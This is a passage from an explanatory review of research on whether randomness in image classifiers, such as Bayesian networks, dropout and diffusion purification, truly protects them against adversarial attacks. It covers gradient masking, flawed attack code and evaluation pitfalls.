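On Fashion-MNIST they again compared a Bayesian network with an infinite mixture, both with two hidden layers of 128 units. A second pair of networks had the same layers but fixed weights, with Gaussian noise added to the input, of variance 0.05 for one network and 0.1 for the other. On CIFAR-10 they trained two wide residual networks, which are much larger image classifiers, with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6.

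The main attack was a single step of the fast gradient method under an $\ell_2$ limit. It used the margin loss for the noisy-input networks and the cross-entropy for the others. Däubener and Fischer used 100 inference samples except when they were varying that number.

### How well the theorems fit

To test the two conditions, they trained versions of the networks with extra input noise, which puts a known limit on the curvature constant $L$. They attacked 100 images using 10 attack samples, calculated the share of images that met each condition, and compared these shares with the measured adversarial accuracy.

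The linear condition matched the measured accuracy closely for short attacks. This match supports the assumption that class scores are nearly linear close to an image. It is weaker evidence about randomness, because the condition would match just as well for a deterministic network with nearly linear scores.

The condition for curved scores was much less informative. The share of images that met it fell towards zero as the attacks got longer, although the network still classified many of these images correctly. Däubener and Fischer attribute this to the high upper limit for $L$, which was 20 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used less noise, which raises the limit to 200. With these limits, even the condition as printed cannot guarantee that an attack will fail if it is longer than about 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST or 0.1 on CIFAR-10, unless the perturbation points away from the boundary. The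 accuracy comparisons used attacks of length 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

### More attack samples

Däubener and Fischer varied the number of attack samples from 1 to 100, and up to 1,000 for some networks. With more samples, every network's accuracy fell and the cosine of the attack angle grew, as the analysis predicts.

The attack stopped improving at different sample counts for different networks. Using more than one sample made little difference against the network with the smaller input noise, and using more than five made little difference against the one with the lower dropout rate. Against the Bayesian network, going from 100 samples to 1,000 brought only a very small further drop.

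The cosine stayed below 1 even with many samples, which Däubener and Fischer attribute to the randomness left at inference. For most of the networks, using the cross-entropy must also have lowered the cosine, because the cross-entropy gradient combines all rival classes instead of following the margin over one of them.

### Comparing the networks

The following accuracies are for attacks with 100 samples, at an $\ell_2$ strength of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. A strength of 1.5 is enough to change every pixel of a Fashion-MNIST image by about 0.05.

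| Network | Unattacked, 100 inference samples | Attacked, 1 inference sample | Attacked, 100 inference samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise 0.05 | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise 0.1 | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout 0.6 | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

In each pair, the network with more varied predictions did better under attack, by 11.5, 3.8 and 4.2 points with 100 inference samples. The standard deviations over ten repeated estimates were below half a point. They reflect random sampling at prediction time, but not differences between training runs.

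The number of inference samples made little difference to accuracy under attack for five of the six networks. The measured gradient norm shrank as the cosine rose, so their product stayed roughly constant, as expected from the cancellation argument. The infinite mixture's accuracy under attack rose by 3.3 percentage points between 1 and 100 inference samples, but its accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%. Its accuracy under attack was about 56% of its unattacked accuracy at both sample counts.

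Däubener and Fischer attribute the differences within each pair to the variance of the gradient. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard deviation of a gradient entry averaged 0.032 for the Bayesian network and 0.096 for the infinite mixture, while their mean gradients had nearly the same length (0.52 and 0.50). For the noisy-input networks, the average standard deviations were 1.57 and 1.83, and the mean gradients had lengths of 49.0 and 48.8.

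The following rough calculation uses these figures but is not in the paper. The variance summed over the 784 pixels is about 3 times the squared length of the mean gradient for the Bayesian network and 28 times for the infinite mixture. Under the earlier approximation for linear scores, an attacker with one sample would need a perturbation 2.0 times the limiting length against the Bayesian network and 5.4 times against the infinite mixture. With 100 samples, these factors fall to 1.01 and 1.13. For both noisy-input networks, the factor with 100 samples is below 1.01.

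This calculation uses averages over images, and it uses the correct class's score instead of the margin, so only the rough size of the results is meaningful. They still suggest that variance explains little of the 3.8-point gap between the noisy-input networks once the attacker uses 100 samples. Another possible cause, given in a footnote in the paper, is that training with more input noise makes a network smoother, which would also help a deterministic classifier.

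For the dropout networks, the paper reports the gradient's standard deviation as 0.0000 in both cases. If that were accurate, the noise would be far too small for the number of attack samples to matter, but accuracy fell when that number rose. The value is probably a rounding or reporting error, so the variance explanation remains unchecked on CIFAR-10. The mean gradient was 16% shorter at the higher dropout rate, which could explain some of the gap without any noise.

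None of the three pairs includes a deterministic network trained in the same way. The results therefore show which random networks were harder to attack, but not how much randomness helped any of them.

### Stronger attacks and saturated outputs

Since a single step is a weak attack, Däubener and Fischer also ran projected gradient descent with 100 steps against the Bayesian network, the infinite mixture and the two dropout networks. Each step used new samples, so even the attack with one sample per step used 100 different networks. Accuracy fell below the single-step results for all four, and more samples per step lowered it further. The infinite mixture was still more accurate than the Bayesian network, and the network with the higher dropout rate was still more accurate than the one with the lower rate. Single-step attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ limit gave the same ordering. Däubener and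 Fischer conclude that their general findings are not due to a weak attack.

However, more steps do not help an attacker when the gradient is zero. A classifier usually turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. If the probability of the correct class is so high that it rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. Däubener and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2020 and computed their attacks from the logits instead.

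The main results of 2022 come from attacks on the averaged probabilities. Däubener and Fischer argue that this is the right choice for a Bayesian network, which averages probabilities, because averaging logits distorts the gradient. In the supplement they also tried a single-step attack on the averaged logits, with 100 samples. It was no stronger than the attack on probabilities against the Bayesian network, but it was stronger against the infinite mixture.

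The 48.0% in the table therefore overstates how well the infinite mixture withstands a single-step attack, and part of its 11.5-point lead comes from the choice of loss. The paper shows the logit results only as curves and reports no attack that combines logits with many steps.

### CIFAR-100

The supplement also covers CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Däubener and Fischer took a large network that other researchers had adversarially trained, with an accuracy of 69.15% on unaltered images. They made it stochastic with a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the loss. They applied the approximation only to the last layer because the network had so many weights.

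Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit printed as 8/225, probably a misprint for the usual 8/255, they measured:

| Attack samples | Adversarial accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.27 |

The pattern matches that of the smaller networks, but the measurements stop at ten samples, where accuracy was still falling. This experiment started from a deterministic network that could have served as a matched baseline, but the paper does not report that network's accuracy under the same attack.

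## Whether the robustness is genuine

Däubener and Fischer have described the effect of random gradients in two ways. In 2020, they and their colleagues called it gradient masking, which is normally a criticism of a defence. In their 2022 paper, Däubener and Fischer presented the attacker's misaligned direction as a source of robustness. They combined the two descriptions in that paper when they wrote of "the advantage of obfuscating the optimal attack direction".

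Both descriptions can be right because "robust" has two meanings. Let $m$ be the averaged network's prediction margin over its closest rival class. The two standards are

$$\text{attack-specific: } m(x+\delta_{\text{attack}})>0 \qquad\quad \text{worst-case: } m(x+\delta)>0 \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p\le\eta .$$

A network that masks its gradients meets the attack-specific standard but not the worst-case one. In the linear example from the geometric analysis, suppose the attacker may use perturbations of length up to 2. The decision boundary is only 1 away, but an attack with ten samples typically fails, while one with 100 succeeds on the same network.

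The 2022 paper is about the attack-specific standard. Researchers who test defences generally use the worst-case standard, since a defender cannot choose the attack.

### The theoretical case for Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues give a theoretical argument for a kind of protection that more attack samples would not remove. They observe that realistic inputs fill only a small part of the input space. For example, most settings of an MNIST image's 784 pixels look like static, not digits. They assume that the realistic inputs form a smooth surface, the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

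Carbone and colleagues then consider a network of unlimited width, fully trained on unlimited data. Its loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so it does not change along the manifold. Any remaining gradient must point straight off the manifold, where the training data do not determine the network's output. For every set of weights with such a gradient $v$, they construct another set with the same predictions on the manifold and the gradient $-v$. Both sets fit the data equally well, so a Bayesian network with an uninformative prior should weight them equally, and their gradients should cancel. Each sampled network could then be easy to attack although the average gradient is zero.

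Finding an opposite for every network does not quite prove that the gradients cancel, because the posterior could still put more total weight on one side. Two years later, in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, the same team (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) described the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and proved it when the data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin.

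Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After training, the mean of this process is a weighted sum of similarities between $x$ and the training inputs $x_n$. If the similarity depends only on the inner product, the mean and its slope in a direction $v$ are

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_n a_n\,g(x^{\top}x_n), \qquad v^{\top}\nabla\bar f(x)=\sum_n a_n\,g'(x^{\top}x_n)\,(v^{\top}x_n).$$

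If $v$ is perpendicular to the subspace, then $v^{\top}x_n=0$ for every training input, so the slope along $v$ is zero. For fully connected networks, the similarity also depends on $x^{\top}x$, whose slope $2v^{\top}x$ is zero for the same reason. This holds for any number of training inputs. The gradient along the subspace, however, vanishes only if the network's loss there is low.

In Däubener and Fischer's terms, the mean gradient $\mu$ is zero in this case. Extra attack samples cannot help, because there is no mean direction to estimate.

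The theorem does not establish worst-case robustness, because it concerns the slope at $x$ and not the prediction some distance away. A step of length $r$ along $v$ increases $x^{\top}x$ by $r^2$, so the averaged prediction may change and its gradient may no longer be zero. Bortolussi and colleagues plot the slope for a small example, and it is zero on the manifold but not everywhere outside it. An attack that starts from a random point near $x$ could therefore find a gradient to follow. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. The guarantee also requires the exact posterior, which variational inference only approximates, and Carbone and colleagues concede that they cannot rigorously tell how close a real network is to the limit.

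### What the Bayesian experiments measured

To see how quickly the gradients cancel in networks of finite width, Bortolussi and colleagues trained small networks on points along a line in a plane. They sampled the Bayesian networks' weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approaches the exact posterior. With 16 hidden units, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was between 0.06 and 0.11 for the Bayesian networks, depending on the assumed noise in the data, and 0.43 for a deterministic network. With 512 units, it was between 0.01 and 0.05 for the Bayesian networks and 0.12 for the deterministic one. The gradients were smaller in the wider networks of both kinds, but the Bayesian gradients were smaller than the deterministic ones throughout.

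The evidence from images is harder to interpret. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images at a strength of 0.1, averaging the loss gradients of 250 posterior samples. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The networks' accuracies were:

| Network | Random changes | One gradient step | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
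| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Carbone and colleagues took the success of the random changes as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as their theory predicts. But in three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack, so the gradient attacks missed harmful perturbations within the limit. The single-step attack also beat the iterated attack in three rows. Athalye and colleagues had listed both patterns as warning signs of gradient masking two years earlier.

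The later experiments by Bortolussi and colleagues look more reliable. They included a deterministic network of the same architecture, and projected gradient descent reduced accuracy more than a single-step attack in every case. At a strength of 0.1 on MNIST, projected gradient descent left the deterministic network with 33.4% accuracy, the variational one with 50.8% and the one trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 86.4%. The network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was also the least accurate on unaltered images, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for the deterministic network. On Fashion-MNIST, at half the strength, the accuracies under attack were 41.0%, 58.1% and 63.9%, in the same order.

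They also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients because it estimates them by changing the input slightly and recording how the output changes. It too was less effective against Bayesian networks. But saturated or noisy outputs can defeat ZOO just as they defeat an ordinary gradient attack, so its failure is weak evidence that no harmful perturbation exists.

### Errors in the attacks

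In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues accept the theoretical analysis but reject the experimental evidence. They examined the published code of the Bayesian robustness papers and found three faults in the attacks by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues:

- The attacks averaged the loss gradients of separate draws instead of differentiating the loss of the averaged prediction.
- The networks' logits were so large that the gradient came out as exactly zero for many images.
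- The code applied the softmax function twice.

The third fault arises because attack software is usually written for networks that output logits, whereas a Bayesian network outputs probabilities. The software then applies a second softmax, which flattens the probabilities. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 100% into about 23%, so the attack uses distorted confidence values.

Feng and colleagues removed the second softmax, differentiated the averaged prediction and divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack. They then tested the resulting images on the original, unscaled network. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 2.19%, where the original paper had reported 97.0%. For variational inference it was 0.07% instead of 93.8%.

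However, the corrections do not explain the whole difference. Feng and colleagues attacked at a strength of 0.3, while the 97.0% came from attacks at 0.1. At 0.3, an ordinary deterministic network also fails almost completely. The new figures show that these Bayesian networks are not robust at the usual MNIST strength, but they do not show how accurate the networks would be under a corrected attack at 0.1.

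Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, using ten posterior samples per attack step and 100 for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ strength of 8/255, they measured:

| Network | Unattacked | One step | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

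Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The best Bayesian network led the deterministic one by 20 points under the single-step attack, but by half a point under the 40-step attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the Bayesian versions of a small convolutional network, including one trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, did slightly worse than the deterministic version under 40 steps.

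A modest advantage would be hard to detect when every network's accuracy is close to zero, so Feng and colleagues also tested weaker attacks. Accuracy under these attacks depended heavily on the random seed and the training settings, and Bayesian networks again showed no marked advantage. Feng and colleagues tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on a network with about 100,000 weights, because the method is too slow for larger ones.

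They also tested an attack on detectors that use uncertainty to spot adversarial examples, an approach Däubener and Fischer had tried in 2020. The attack uses 40 steps to cause a misclassification and another 40 to make the network more certain of it. They mixed equal numbers of altered and clean images, let each network reject the images it was least certain about, and averaged its accuracy over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5% and random rejection 50%. On MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% and the other three methods between 18% and 27%, so those three mostly rejected the clean images first. The detection scores from 2020 therefore probably overstate how well the infinite mixture would detect adversarial examples that were also designed to reduce its uncertainty.

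### How far the criticism reaches

Feng and colleagues do not cite Däubener and Fischer, and they did not test infinite mixtures or networks with noisy inputs. They also allowed much larger perturbations. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, whereas Däubener and Fischer used 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST the corresponding lengths are 2.8 and 1.5. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because one random network can be harder to attack than another with small perturbations even if both fail under larger ones.

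Feng and colleagues' recommendations are still a useful check on the 2022 experiments. They advise attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, which Däubener and Fischer did. They also tell testers to leave all random components on, watch for gradients that fall to zero, and raise the perturbation strength until the network fails. If it never fails, they suggest attacking a deterministic network built from the posterior's parameters, which is close to the MEAN attack that Däubener and colleagues proposed in 2020. If projected gradient descent is unsuccessful, they recommend AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.

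Another recommendation is to check for a second softmax. Feng and colleagues traced one such error to the way researchers had combined a Bayesian network with CleverHans, an attack library. Däubener and Fischer also used CleverHans, in 2020 and 2022. Their attacks did not necessarily contain the error, but anyone repeating the experiments should rule it out, particularly for the attacks on averaged probabilities.

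However, passing a set of checks does not prove that a network is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic and colleagues, 2022) addresses the habit of treating the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a complete test. It presents a random defence that shows none of the signs, although its robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients. Däubener and Fischer's finding that iterated attacks beat single steps therefore offers limited reassurance, because it rules out only one of the signs.

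### Randomness and accuracy

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues studied defences that randomly transform each image before classifying it. They found that many of these defences have too little randomness to stop even ordinary projected gradient descent, which doesn't average gradients over random draws. They also found that the classifier has to learn to ignore the random transformations to stay accurate, but the better it ignores them, the less they disturb the attacker's gradient.

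In the 2022 measurements, the infinite mixture with a single inference sample was about four points less accurate on unaltered images than the less variable Bayesian network. Averaging over 100 samples removed this disadvantage but took 100 times as much computation per prediction. Averaging therefore lets a network with varied draws predict accurately, but an attacker can also average over the draws.

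### Repeated attempts and fixed random draws

Randomness can also help the attacker. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can submit the same image many times and needs only one misclassification. If the network makes new random draws each time and classifies the image correctly with probability $p$, it is right in all $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. For $p=0.9$ and $N=10$, this is about 35%. A deterministic network gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

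More inference samples reduce the problem by pushing $p$ towards 0 or 1, but they do not remove it. In the linear example with 100 inference samples, a perturbation slightly too short to reach the averaged network's boundary still succeeded about 5% of the time. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. Lucas and colleagues found the same effect in randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell with repeated attempts even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies of the input.

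They then tested whether three random defences needed their randomness. They reset the random seed before every prediction, so the attacker's gradient and the final classification used the same noise. This removes the mismatch that Däubener and Fischer analyse but leaves the rest of the defence in place, so it is a more direct test than comparing two random networks.

For randomised smoothing, the random and fixed versions were equally robust once they averaged about five noisy copies. A second defence adds noise to an image and then adjusts it towards one that is more likely under its model. Its random and fixed versions were also nearly identical in robustness. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the averaging and the adjustment, both of which work without new random draws.

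The third defence, DiffPure, fits this conclusion less well. It adds noise to the image, cleans the image with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), and then classifies it. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed seed, against 88% for the random version. Alternating between two seeds raised it to 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version.

Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version keeps most of the robustness, but a loss of 21 points is substantial. The quick recovery with three seeds is also suspicious. An attacker who knows that there are only three noise patterns can average over all of them, so this defence should be easier to attack than one with unlimited randomness. It was just as hard to attack, which suggests that the attack worked poorly when the gradient varied even slightly.

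The fixed-seed test has its own bias, because it lets an attacker exploit weaknesses that one set of draws has by chance. In the linear example, an attacker who knew the 100 inference samples needed a perturbation of length 0.71, while one who knew only the mean gradient needed length 1. The difference in robustness between a random defence and its fixed version can therefore exaggerate what randomness adds to the averaged classifier.

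### Recent work on diffusion-based purification

Later research on defences like DiffPure has attributed more of their robustness to randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2025) describes tests in which the attacker knows the random numbers the defence will use. The results suggest that these defences rely mainly on randomness to keep attackers from finding effective directions, and that they may have limited ability to remove perturbations. This is close to Däubener and Fischer's explanation, applied to much larger models.

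Kassis, Hengartner and Yu are more critical in *DiffBreak* (2025). They attribute much of the reported robustness to incorrectly computed gradients and to tests that purify each adversarial image only once. When they corrected the gradients and allowed repeated submissions, the robustness collapsed. They recommend classifying several purified copies of each image and taking a majority vote, which recovers part of the robustness. To test a random defence fairly, researchers therefore have to state how many draws the attacker averages over, how many the defence combines, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

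The case for randomness is stronger when the attacker cannot compute gradients. An attacker who sees only the network's output scores has to estimate each slope from the difference between two scores. If the scores carry random noise of size $s$ and the attacker changes the input by $h$, the error in the slope is roughly $s/h$, which is large when $h$ is small. The attacker can average out the noise, but this takes more queries, which the network's operator can limit or charge for. Lucas and colleagues, who advise against randomness when the attacker has full access, acknowledge that it increases robustness to such attacks.
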